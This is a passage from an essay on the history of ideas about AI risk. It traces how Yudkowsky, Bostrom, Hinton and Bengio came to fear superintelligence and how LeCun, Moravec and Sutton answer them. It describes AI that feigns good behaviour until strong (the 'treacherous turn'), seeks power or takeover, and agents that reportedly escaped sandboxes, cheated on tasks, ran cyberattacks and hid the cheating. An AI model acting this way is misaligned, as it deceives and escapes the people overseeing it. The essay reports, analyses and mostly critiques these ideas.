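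He called it interim because he thought people did not know what life was for, and that a greater mind would find out. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that "questions of morality are questions of truth". He argued that a machine that kept redesigning itself would keep checking its goals against everything else it knew. It would eventually drop, for good, any goal its programmers had simply given it, because that goal would have no deeper justification, but it would keep any goal that followed from the truth. He gave an 85% chance that, beyond some level of intelligence, the true goals were certain to win.

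On this view, programming a machine to care about people was a mistake. Yudkowsky thought such goals were very unlikely to last and warned that the attempt was "incredibly dangerous and must not be tried".

Yudkowsky did not assume that the truth would favour humanity. He wrote that if the machines needed atoms and did not value humans, everyone would die. He saw excellent arguments on both sides of each question, and said they changed every month. In September 1998, in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he was still sure that the superhuman "Powers" would be ethical, but no longer sure that this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms". He asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died giving birth to something greater. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote more cheerfully, "Our role in the cosmos is to become or create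 our successors."

Moravec had welcomed machine successors as children who would carry on human culture. Yudkowsky welcomed them even if they did not resemble people, because he expected them to know what was right.

### Why the odds did not matter

In the September message, Yudkowsky wrote that his commitment to the singularity would hardly change if the probabilities of the darker outcomes varied between 0% and 90%. Ten years later, he reconstructed the argument behind this in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. He had reasoned that if life has no meaning, all outcomes are worth the same, so that possibility cannot favour one choice over another. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning, and build a superintelligence to discover it.

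For example, suppose there is only a 10% chance that life has a meaning. In that case, building the machine is worth 100 and waiting is worth 50. If life has no meaning, both are worth nothing:

Build: 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10

Wait: 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 0 = 5

Building is the better choice, and it would still be if the chance were 1%. But the "0.9 × 0" in the line for building assumes that death does not matter if life has no ultimate meaning. Most people would want to live anyway. If dying in that case counts as −20, building is worth 10 − 18 = −8, and waiting becomes better.

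### An institute to build the machine

Yudkowsky also had a practical reason to hurry. In *Raised in Technophilia*, another essay from 2008, he recalls a debate about nanotechnology in 1997 or 1998. Other enthusiasts claimed that walls of diamond would make defence easy. He pointed out that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon, and realised for the first time that intelligent life on Earth could die out. He then decided that AI had to come before nanotechnology, which gave him a new reason to pursue the plan he already had.

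In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) wanted to build a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and improves itself. The target was 2010, or preferably 2005. Volunteers would write the core of the program in public, and companies would adopt early versions because these made software cheaper to develop. A nonprofit would pay for the final stage. Yudkowsky expected some of the public to object, and he wanted supporters to fight attempts to regulate AI and, if they lost, to evade the rules. He thought the project might have to move to Australia or even China.

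Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 with money from Brian Atkins. By then he thought a small private team could write the seed AI, so he dropped his plan to develop it publicly. The institute set out to build a superintelligence, although he already believed it might kill everyone.

Yudkowsky's first serious doubt concerned Atkins. He writes in *That Tiny Note of Discord* that it occurred to him in 2000 that some people would prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. Atkins was probably one of them, and Yudkowsky did not want to take his money for a project that ignored his wishes. He began to design a fallback morality, in case superintelligences did not discover goals of their own.

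He regarded this as a small fix, but it made him work out how a programmer could give a machine any morality at all. He published the result in 2001. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* describes the design features needed to make an AI benevolent. Three years earlier, he had said that nobody should try to give a superintelligence human goals.

### The independence of intelligence and goals

In 2001 Yudkowsky still treated friendliness as a precaution. He writes in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he changed his mind because of a science fiction story he was trying to write, which involved a physical effect that allowed only certain outcomes. He compared this effect with natural selection and human intelligence, and saw that all three steer events into a narrow range of possibilities. Natural selection does this without understanding or caring about anything, so a process can be very effective at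 producing an outcome whether or not the outcome is good.

Applied to a machine, the argument runs as follows:

1. The machine has a model of the world, which predicts what each possible action would lead to.
2. It also has a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score.
3. It chooses the action with the highest expected score.
4. Greater intelligence improves the predictions and finds more actions to choose from, but the scoring rule can stay the same.

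Suppose the rule counts only paperclips. If the machine studies ethics, it will learn to predict what people consider wrong and may use this knowledge to avoid alarming them. But like Muehlhauser's Mickey Mouse machine, it has no reason to replace its rule with a kinder one.

Bostrom later named this claim the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Yudkowsky had argued in 1998 that a machine would discard any goal that lacked a deeper justification. But a machine needs some goal to decide that another is worth discarding, and a demand for justification is only one goal it might have.

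Yudkowsky now reexamined the AI he had designed in 1997 and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run. In 1998 he had accepted that people might die for the sake of something better, but this design would have killed them without producing anything better.

The orthogonality thesis is about which goals are possible, so a person can accept it without thinking that dangerous goals are likely or expecting a catastrophe. To argue that danger was likely, Yudkowsky relied partly on a second claim, instrumental convergence, which holds that machines with very different goals would have similar reasons to gather resources and avoid being stopped, as Minsky's chess player would. He also had to show that designers would probably fail to specify a safe goal. The economist Bryan Caplan, who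 disputed Yudkowsky's case, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of Yudkowsky's wording too full of jargon to judge (Caplan 2016).

Some philosophers reject the thesis because they think that anyone who fully understands a moral truth will be moved to act on it. Yudkowsky's earlier belief depended on a similar view. Goertzel instead challenges the picture of a fixed scoring rule, arguing that a real mind's goals drift with experience.

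### How reliable the later account is

Yudkowsky wrote these recollections in September 2008 and acknowledged their weaknesses. He could not bear to read his old work, people who had been there had already corrected him once, and he was unsure of the order or even the years of the events. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* dates the realisation to late 2002, while LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* puts the last step in 2003. He was also trying to persuade others who wanted to build AGI to stop and think, and his own conversion was a useful example.

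The texts from the time support the main outline, showing that he opposed programmed goals in 1998 and was designing them in 2001. The story about the science fiction plot is harder to check because it depends on his memory.

### The institute changes its aim

After the change, Yudkowsky decided he was not ready to write code for an AGI and first had to learn how to make one safe. He recalled that a researcher lost a great deal of status by admitting this. One reader of his 2008 essay, apparently DeepMind's future co-founder Shane Legg, objected that working out how to make an AGI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful one, so a cautious team would probably not be first. Another reader replied that there was no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner.

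The institute came to describe its purpose as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky expected that, by default, researchers with shallow insight would build an AI that improved itself haphazardly, and that its values might drift before it became clever enough to make them permanent. He thought the argument would hold even if the explosion took two years instead of a week.

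He still wanted to build a superintelligence. He also still wanted an intelligence explosion, but one that started with a friendly AI. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem, so the institute's mission was to "just go do it".

### Bostrom's route from transhumanism to *Superintelligence*

Bostrom changed his position less than Yudkowsky did. He had joined the Extropians in the 1990s and taken one of his estimates of the brain's computing power from Moravec, but he was already treating control of superintelligence as an unsolved problem in 1998.

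Bostrom's paper *Existential Risks* (2002), in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, defines an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Besides extinction, this includes a future in which people survive but never become posthuman, and one in which posthumans exist but gradually lose everything that people value. The last possibility resembles the future that Moravec forecast and accepted as progress, in which competition replaces human minds piece by piece.

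In 2003 he argued that safety matters far more than speed. If a civilisation could flourish for a billion years, raising its chance of surviving by one percentage point is worth 1% of that time, or 10 million years, and would justify a delay of almost that length. This is the opposite of Yudkowsky's 1996 rule, although both start from the same hope for an enormous future. The argument also gives little weight to the people who would die during the delay, whom Goertzel wanted AGI to save.

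*The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) describes how Bostrom gained an institutional base for this work at Oxford. In 2005 James Martin, a computing entrepreneur, gave the university more than £70 million, a small part of which paid for the Future of Humanity Institute. Its early research was mainly about the ethics of human enhancement. Bostrom and Anders Sandberg also set out the technical advances that brain emulation would require. When machine learning began to improve quickly in the early 2010s, the institute largely wound down its work on enhancement. Bostrom was writing a book on catastrophic risks, and its chapter on AI grew into the whole book.

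*Superintelligence* (2014) combines the orthogonality thesis with instrumental convergence and describes a problem with testing machines. A machine with bad goals might behave well while it is weak, because people would otherwise switch it off, and turn on them once it is strong enough. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. If he was right, Goertzel's plan to build artificial toddlers and watch how they behaved could give false reassurance. Only a machine that understands its situation well enough to deceive people could do this, so tests of simpler systems could still reveal a great deal.

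Bostrom also considered a technologically advanced future in which nobody is conscious, which he called "a Disneyland without children". Penrose had raised the question of consciousness against Moravec in 1990. Bostrom worried that competition might favour machines that lacked consciousness, though he did not think machines were incapable of it.

The book became a bestseller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it. Ough writes that Musk's later donation to Bostrom's institute was the first major funding for technical work on AI safety.

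### What they kept from Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil

Yudkowsky and Bostrom still believed that machines could greatly surpass people, and that an AI able to improve itself might do so quickly. They still took brain emulation seriously. They also kept Vinge's argument that people could not safely rely on confining a superhuman mind.

These writers put less emphasis on dates. Yudkowsky said the singularity he worked on has "little to do with Moore's Law", the trend on which Moravec and Kurzweil built their forecasts. He also came to reject part of Vinge's claim that nobody could foresee what would follow it. A beginner cannot predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win. Similarly, people might not know how a superintelligence would act, but they could expect it to achieve its goals.

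Yudkowsky and Bostrom disagreed with Moravec and Kurzweil mainly about whether machines would inherit human values. Moravec expected they would because people would raise them, and Kurzweil expected the same because machines would come from human civilisation. Yudkowsky and Bostrom thought a machine would have human values only if its designers found a way to build them in.

### A break or a family quarrel

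Some evidence suggests that Yudkowsky broke with transhumanism. He wrote that his "childhood technophilia finally broke" in 2002, and Ough describes Yudkowsky's excitement about AI turning to terror. The Future of Humanity Institute's move away from enhancement could reflect a similar change in Bostrom, although Ough attributes it to progress in machine learning and the institute's habit of moving on from established topics.

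But Yudkowsky kept the central transhumanist hopes throughout the change. In *Singularity Fun Theory* (January 2002), he asked whether eternal life would be boring and whether people would ever run out of fun. That December, around the time of his realisation, he wrote that he wanted organisations to work on human intelligence enhancement, and offered his ideas to anyone who could find at least $100 million a year. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008), he wrote that death and old age were the first things he thought of as bad luck for humans. He also denied that technophilia had been his ultimate flaw, and blamed his lack of rigour instead.

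The evidence for a quarrel within transhumanism is therefore stronger. He seems to have used "technophilia" to mean his confidence that the future could not go wrong, since he still wanted the future that transhumanists had promised. Bostrom's definition of existential risk also supports this reading, because it counts a permanent failure to become posthuman as a catastrophe.

Yudkowsky broke much more clearly with his earlier politics. In 1999 he was ready to move a project abroad to escape regulation. By 2025 he and Nate Soares wanted governments to halt the development of superintelligence worldwide because, in The Spectator's summary, such a machine would have utterly foreign goals, and training it to be nice would not change them.

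## AI scientists who dismissed the singularity and later changed their minds

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the dangers of AI to a wide public in 2014, but many AI researchers still considered them remote. In *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017), Burton, Koenig and colleagues advised university teachers that the singularity was probably "a low-probability problem" compared with issues such as unemployment and killer robots, though the stakes were extremely high.

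In 2023 three eminent scientists who had held similar views said they had changed their minds. One was Hofstadter, who had organised the Stanford symposium of 2000. The others, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had done much of the work on neural networks that made modern AI possible, and shared the 2018 Turing Award for it with Yann LeCun, who remains unconvinced.

### Hofstadter

Hofstadter used to make fun of Kurzweil's and Moravec's books. In a 2007 interview with *American Scientist*, he compared them to good food blended with dog excrement, because the sound ideas were so hard to separate from the crazy ones. A year later, he said any singularity was centuries away.

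Hofstadter was less calm in private. In 2014 he and his former student Melanie Mitchell met about 20 AI engineers at Google, several of whom had entered the field after reading his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He told them he was terrified. Mitchell later explained in a book that he feared simple methods might produce music and ideas as good as those of the people he most admired, which would make human minds seem shallow. He was not thinking of a machine takeover.

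In a podcast interview posted in June 2023, Hofstadter said that after ChatGPT and GPT-4, he feared machines might eclipse people in five years or in twenty, though he had no way of knowing. He thought about it almost all the time, and it depressed him. When he learned about computers around 1960, a single typing error could ruin a program, and getting such rigid machines to think fluidly had seemed a distant goal. Since then, programs had beaten the best players at chess and Go, translated between languages and written poetry.

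He was especially surprised that signals in a language model travel in only one direction, from input to output. His books explain the self as a product of loops, and he said he had been naive to think that deep thinking required them. But language models do have one loop, because each word a model produces becomes part of its input for the next. Their success does not prove that thinking is possible without loops, although this loop is much simpler than the ones he had in mind.

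Hofstadter said people would soon have "handed the baton over to our successors". He could imagine accepting this over hundreds of years, but not over a few years. He said it almost felt as if people deserved to be eclipsed, because they forget things and contradict themselves. Minsky had told Horgan something similar in 1993, but he was enthusiastic about the idea, while Hofstadter hated it.

That July, Hofstadter was still warning against treating GPT-4 as an authority on the world, because it had experienced nothing but text, according to The Decoder's *"Gödel, Escher, Bach" author Douglas Hofstadter fears AI* (2023). This warning is compatible with his change of mind, because an unreliable program can still be improving very quickly. His change of mind is good evidence that his reasons for expecting machines to lag behind people had failed. But he did not measure how quickly machines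 were improving, so it is weak evidence about when they will overtake people.

### Hinton and the advantages of digital minds

Hinton's change of mind in 2023 was mainly about when human-level AI would arrive. He had once expected it much later than Vinge or Kurzweil did, but he was never confident that it would turn out well. At a Royal Society meeting in 2015, he said it would come "no sooner than 2070", as Khatchadourian (2015) reported in *The Doomsday Invention*. He told Bostrom he was in the "hopeless" camp, because he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. He also said less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, though a baby can control its mother.

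In a television interview in March 2023, Hinton said he had until recently thought general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years away, but now thought it might be 20 years away or less. He left Google in May, partly because he was 75 and partly to speak about the danger of AI. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people.

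He gave two reasons, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*. One was the rapid progress of language models. The other was that digital minds can share what they learn in a way that brains cannot. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, sets out this second argument, which works as follows:

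1. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection.
2. Digital computers can run thousands of identical copies of the network, and each copy can study different data.
3. Each copy works out how its weights should change to take account of what it has seen.
4. The copies average these changes and all adopt the result, so that each one benefits from everything the others studied.

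Suppose one weight is 0.50 and there are three copies. From its own data, the first copy calculates a change of +0.04, the second −0.01, and the third +0.03. The average change is +0.02, so all three copies set the weight to 0.52.

People cannot do this, because no two brains have the same connections. A teacher has to put knowledge into words, and the student has to work out what they mean. Speech carries about 39 bits per second, according to a figure that Bengio cites. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange roughly a trillion bits when they average their changes. To pass on that many bits by talking would take:

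1,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 39 bits per second ≈ 25.6 billion seconds, or more than 800 years

This comparison exaggerates the difference in useful knowledge. Most of the trillion bits describe tiny adjustments, while a single sentence can give listeners a new idea that builds on what they already know. Extra copies also help less and less once they start learning the same things. Still, the advantage is real, and AI companies use it whenever they train a large model on many chips at once. Kurzweil had made a simpler version of the point at Stanford in 2000.

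In an interview with the journalist Scott Pelley, excerpted by Digital Scholarship, Hinton also said that the largest chatbots had about a trillion connections and a human brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbots held far more knowledge. He inferred that they might have a better way of getting knowledge into their connections. But chatbots are also trained on vastly more text than any person could read, and a brain has to see, move and keep a body alive. The comparison supports his view that machines can hold more knowledge, but not that they learn more from each example.

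Hinton had previously considered building computers that worked more like brains, using low-power circuits whose learning would depend on their individual quirks. He called this mortal computation, because the knowledge would die with the hardware. A digital network is "immortal" in his sense because its saved weights can be run on another machine. "So we've got immortality, but it's not for us," he said at a conference that May, as Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Moravec and Kurzweil had hoped that people could also achieve this immortality by becoming software.

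Hinton needed a further argument to show that machines would harm people, and he relied on instrumental convergence, as Yudkowsky and Bostrom had. He thought that a machine able to set its own subgoals would soon seek more control, and that it could get it by manipulating people, because it would have read every novel and everything Machiavelli wrote. In *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023), Hinton said that nobody knew how to stop machines from ever wanting to take control.

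### Bengio's account of his own resistance

Bengio began his research career in 1986 and for most of it thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he recalls reading a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book about machines that pursue the wrong objectives. He followed the argument but did not apply it to his own work. He supported rules against discrimination and a ban on autonomous weapons, and thought loss of control would matter only in the distant future.

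When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Bengio looked for its mistakes and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by its abilities than reassured by its flaws. He had argued in his own papers that neural networks lacked something needed for deliberate reasoning, but GPT-4 reasoned noticeably better, probably just because OpenAI had used more computing power and more or better data. He had also spent over two years on a method that might supply what was missing. If bigger models were already reasoning better and his method might do the rest, human-level AI could be near. He now estimated, with 90% confidence, that it would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

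In March 2023 Bengio signed the open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He credits a talk Hinton gave that May with explaining why machines that matched people would automatically surpass them. The talk came after he signed the letter, so it could have strengthened his new view but not started it.

Bengio thinks he resisted the conclusion for so long because it threatened his sense of himself as someone who did good. He told TIME that it was like believing you had acted well all your life and then learning that you had been building a bomb. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) wrote that he had fallen into motivated reasoning and believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. His love for his young grandson made the danger harder to ignore.

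Motives like these may explain why some researchers dismiss the risk, but they are not evidence that the risk is real. Someone who has become famous for warning about AI also has a reason to keep believing the warnings. Bengio acknowledged in 2023 that he was probably still biased, and urged people on both sides to examine their feelings. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote that he would really like someone to convince him there was no need to worry.

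### What they have argued since

In May 2023 Hinton signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Less than two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, cited the scientists' warnings when he proposed global oversight of AI. Fisher and Severini object that Guterres presented the warnings as the view of experts in general, although experts were deeply divided.

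Hinton has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10% to 20%. In August 2025 he proposed giving machines something like maternal instincts, returning to his example of a mother and her baby. He also compared AI to a "cute tiger cub", which is safe to keep only if you can be sure it won't want to kill you when it grows up (Fortune, 2025). But he has not explained how engineers would build a mother's concern into a machine. Evolution took millions of years to produce it, and Yudkowsky had struggled with much the same problem since 2001.

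In September 2026 Hinton briefed US senators. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports his warning that subgoals might lead a machine to want to get rid of people even if nobody intended harm. The next month he and Bengio signed a letter with hundreds of other scientists, as Constantin (2026) reports in *'We're creating alien beings'*. The letter proposed a global organisation to write rules for confining AI models with hacking abilities and to log escapes. Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, reports that by November Hinton thought machines were close to developing their successors without human help, and that he wanted to slow the work down.

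Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, has said that all of Hinton's predictions were wrong and that the 10% to 20% figure has no scientific basis. According to Constantin, Hinton replied that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Huang has a point about Hinton's record. In 2016 Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still need them. However, Hinton's estimate of 2070 now looks too cautious, so he has made mistakes in both directions.

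Huang is also right that the figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, but people often have to act before they can measure a risk. Bengio gives the example of Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard in 1939. Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10% and thought the cautious course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would work and take precautions. Szilard's approach makes more sense when the harm would be irreversible, though it leaves open which precautions are worth taking.

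Bengio has concentrated on building an alternative. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit trying to develop advanced AI that will not deceive people and will respect their safety instructions. Canada and Germany have since given it C$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

In September 2026 Yoshua Bengio addressed the UN Security Council about recent incidents with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. In October he urged employees of the leading AI companies to leave if they truly put safety first. He granted that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack, but thought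 their safety work was not slowing the AI race enough. However, the companies might become less careful if only their most cautious employees left.

### Why they changed their minds

All three scientists knew the main arguments years before they became alarmed. Hofstadter had read Kurzweil and Moravec by 2000, Hinton discussed the subject with Bostrom in 2015, and Bengio had read Russell's draft by 2019. They changed their public positions only after seeing what language models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do, which persuaded them that very capable machines might come soon. The models of 2023 could not show what goals a machine more intelligent than people would have, so Hinton and Bengio relied on the arguments of earlier writers on AI risk for that question.

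Temperament may also matter. According to Fisher and Severini, Hinton attributed the disagreement between optimists and pessimists to mood, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed". Mood cannot be the whole explanation, because he was already gloomy in 2015, when he thought the machines were more than half a century away.

The three men say little about transhumanist sources. Hinton named no earlier writer when he summarized his argument in 2023. In his account that year, Bengio named Russell, Hinton and Allan Dafoe, but not Bostrom, Yudkowsky or Vinge. He compared the dispute with the one between Fermi and Szilard. Some of the ideas could have reached him indirectly, since Russell's book discusses Bostrom's arguments and Dafoe had led a research group at Bostrom's institute. In 2026 Bengio wrote that AI researchers had predicted most of the current harms years or even decades earlier,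 and he wondered whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened.

### LeCun and other sceptics

Yann LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta before he founded AMI Labs. In October 2026 he said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He also called effective altruism "super toxic" (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*). The movement looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and its supporters have funded much of the research on AI safety. His dislike of it doesn't show whether AI is dangerous, and he has other reasons for his confidence.

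LeCun thinks language models are a dead end because they do not reliably understand cause and effect in the physical world. His company is working on world models, which predict how an action will change the surroundings. For example, a household robot with a good world model would predict that pulling a tablecloth would bring down the glasses. At a meeting in Seoul on 12 October, LeCun said that AI could prove theorems and pass professional exams, but robots still struggled with chores that ten-year-olds can do without training, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026).

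This is Moravec's paradox again, and recent progress in mathematics does not refute it. Rodney Brooks, whose doubts are also about physical skill, argued in September 2025 that humanoid robots would not become dexterous by watching videos of people. Human hands depend on thousands of touch sensors, and video does not record what they detect. Brooks and LeCun have good reason to expect robots to master housework later than many companies promise. But an AI system does not need physical skill to break into a computer network, so their argument gives little reason to discount the dangers Bengio described to the Security Council.

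According to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, LeCun made a broader claim at the same meeting, that current AI merely reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development. Those exceptions are large, because they make up much of what AI researchers do. Machines that excel at both could help design their successors, as Good predicted, long before they could do household tasks such as cleaning a kitchen.

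Mitchell heard Hofstadter describe his fears in person but was not persuaded. In 2023 she argued that tests could make language models look more intelligent than they were, because the models might have seen similar questions in training or found shortcuts to the answers. This is still a good reason to be careful with exam scores, but it applies less to a new mathematical proof, which other people can check.

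LeCun also expects progress to be gradual and doesn't think a machine able to rule humanity will appear suddenly. He may be right, but Hinton's argument about subgoals does not require a sudden jump. People could hand over control a little at a time, as *Life* warned in 1970.

LeCun blames the recent incidents on leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments in which companies run AI agents. Better sandboxes would help, and the letter that Hinton and Bengio signed also asks for containment standards. But a faulty sandbox explains only how the agents got out, not why they attacked other computers or concealed what they had done. Vinge's objection to relying on confinement also becomes stronger as machines become more capable.

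LeCun compares AI safety to engineering a jet, and thinks proper standards would make AI safer than jets. Engineers made jets safe partly by investigating crashes, which worked because no crash could destroy the aviation industry. Hinton would reply that people might not get a second chance with a machine that took over. LeCun can answer that today's systems are not clever enough to take over, but that will no longer hold if AMI Labs builds what he thinks they lack.

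## Researchers who still welcome machine successors

LeCun is calm about AI because he doubts that machines will take over, but Moravec is calm even though he has expected it since the 1970s. A few years after *Robot* came out, he stopped publishing and giving talks because he was tired of travelling to persuade people and preferred to work on Seegrid, the industrial robot company he had founded. In April 2026 he finally agreed to an interview, according to Gwern (2026), a pseudonymous essayist who had hoped to question him and expected the article to appear in *New York* magazine. In July the Chinese news site Huxiu published a detailed retelling, *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026).

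### Moravec at 77

Moravec lives in a retirement community in Pennsylvania. He has myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, and spends most of the day in a reclining chair, where he discusses nuclear power and starship designs with ChatGPT. He told the journalist that AI was progressing roughly as he had predicted and would not take much longer. His newest robot vacuum cleaner is the first he has had that does what he hoped for in the 1980s.

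Moravec admitted one large mistake. He had expected engineers to write an advanced AI module by module, and so decide its goals in every detail. Instead, developers train neural networks on data, and the networks gain abilities that nobody programmed. Hinton had worked on such networks down the corridor from him at Carnegie Mellon, but Moravec did not take them seriously. He compared them to a cargo cult, whose followers build a control tower out of bamboo and wait for aeroplanes to land. He thought that copying the form of a brain without understanding it should not work, and he was astonished when it produced ChatGPT.

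This mistake damages Moravec's case for welcoming the machines, which relied on their sharing human values and, at first, obeying laws written into their programs. If nobody writes a machine's motives, neither safeguard is available. Moravec accepts this. According to Huxiu, he said that neural networks already find ways around the limits people set, and that people will have to make way for them regardless. He has lost his best reason to expect machines to share human values, but he is no more troubled by the outcome than before.

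Moravec recalled a debate in Germany in which Weizenbaum told a sympathetic audience that Moravec was describing the genocide of biological humans. Moravec remembered thinking that no species lasts forever. But the fact that every species eventually dies out doesn't justify killing one off, just as the fact that every person dies doesn't justify murder.

Moravec no longer wants to be uploaded. He thinks it sounds uncomfortable and rather painful, and he said he never expected to live long enough for it. Moravec does not now fit Zorpette's suspicion that such forecasts suit middle-aged men who hope to escape death, though his early essays were more hopeful about joining the machines.

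### Sutton's four premises

Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In a 2015 talk, quoted in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he imagined that every precaution failed and AI killed everyone, then asked whether it was "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". He later told Jacobin that human understanding and consciousness could go on "without meat humans". Quillian had declared a similar loyalty to intelligence in 1970, if *Life* quoted him correctly.

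Sutton gave a talk called "AI Succession" in 2023. In September 2025 he set out the argument for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level, and will go on to build superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

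He concluded that succession to AI or AI-augmented people is inevitable. In a keynote speech that month, reported in the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he gave the same four premises and told the audience to embrace the outcome "with courage, pride and a sense of adventure".

Governments that disagree about how to run the world can sometimes still restrain a technology. In 1987 countries that agreed on little else began to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Those chemicals had affordable substitutes, however, and giving up superintelligence would be a far greater sacrifice. Recent progress makes it easy to believe that researchers will build machines that match and then surpass human intelligence, although they may do so without ever understanding how intelligence works.

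The claim that intelligence brings power is harder to assess. It fits the history of humans and other animals, but the cleverest people seldom rule human societies, where power also depends on property, votes and weapons. A superintelligence might acquire all of these, but it would need time and opportunity, which people could try to deny it. The claim also gives no date beyond "over time". Sutton's conclusion would still hold after a century's delay, though such a delay would matter greatly to everyone now alive.

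The conclusion covers very different futures. If people choose to augment themselves and live on, few would call it the end of humanity. But Sutton did not always present augmentation as an alternative to AI. In 2023, Turing Post quoted him as saying that our successors would be enhanced humans and then AIs, which makes enhanced humans only an intermediate stage.

### From likely to acceptable

The four premises do not include the claim that succession would be good, and Sutton granted that some versions of it would be bad. Patel accepted all four and the conclusion, but still wanted to steer AI towards an outcome that was good for people. The computer scientist David Duvenaud, interviewed by Robert Wiblin, thinks that humans are likely to lose power to AI and that this would be bad. Sutton needs further reasons to show that succession is acceptable as well as likely, and he offered several.

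One argument for welcoming machine successors is that people have tried to understand the mind for thousands of years, so building one would be a triumph. This is a good reason to be proud of the science, but people could gain the same understanding without handing the world over to machines.

Sutton also invited people to take the point of view of the universe. In his account, dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life, which reproduces without knowing how it works. Now life is designing intelligence that its makers understand and can change. But a later stage is not always better; the stars, for example, will eventually burn out. His description also fits today's AI poorly. Moravec was surprised that people had grown these systems without designing their abilities, and Sutton himself complained in the interview that large language models are "so uncontrolled, so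 unknown".

He then suggested that people can choose to regard AIs as offspring and celebrate their achievements, or as strangers and be horrified. That choice does not change how the AIs will behave, and Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would happily hand power to a generation of them.

Sutton answered that he was open to change because he thought the present was "pretty bad". Patel pointed out that a Russian tired of the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change was coming before supporting the Bolsheviks. Sutton's last argument, an appeal to humility, was that humans should not feel that being here first entitles them to control the future, and that they should concentrate on their own lives and families. But people can want their families to survive the century without trying to control the universe.

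Telling people not to resist something inevitable also poses a problem. Resistance that cannot change anything does little harm, and if it can delay succession or make it gentler, people need a reason not to try.

### Schmidhuber's machines in space

Jürgen Schmidhuber co-invented long short-term memory, a type of neural network that companies widely used for speech recognition and translation in the 2010s. In talks and interviews, he has compared the arrival of self-improving AI to the origin of life. He advises people to stop seeing themselves as the crown of creation and to find beauty in being part of a larger process, which is close to Sutton's point of view of the universe.

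Schmidhuber is less worried than Moravec was in 1995 about what the machines would do to people. He expects them to leave for space, where most of the energy and raw material is, and to be interested mainly in one another. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a machine that wanted energy would have good reason to look elsewhere. But machines with no interest in Earth could still cut off its sunlight by surrounding the Sun with solar panels.

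### Page and Musk

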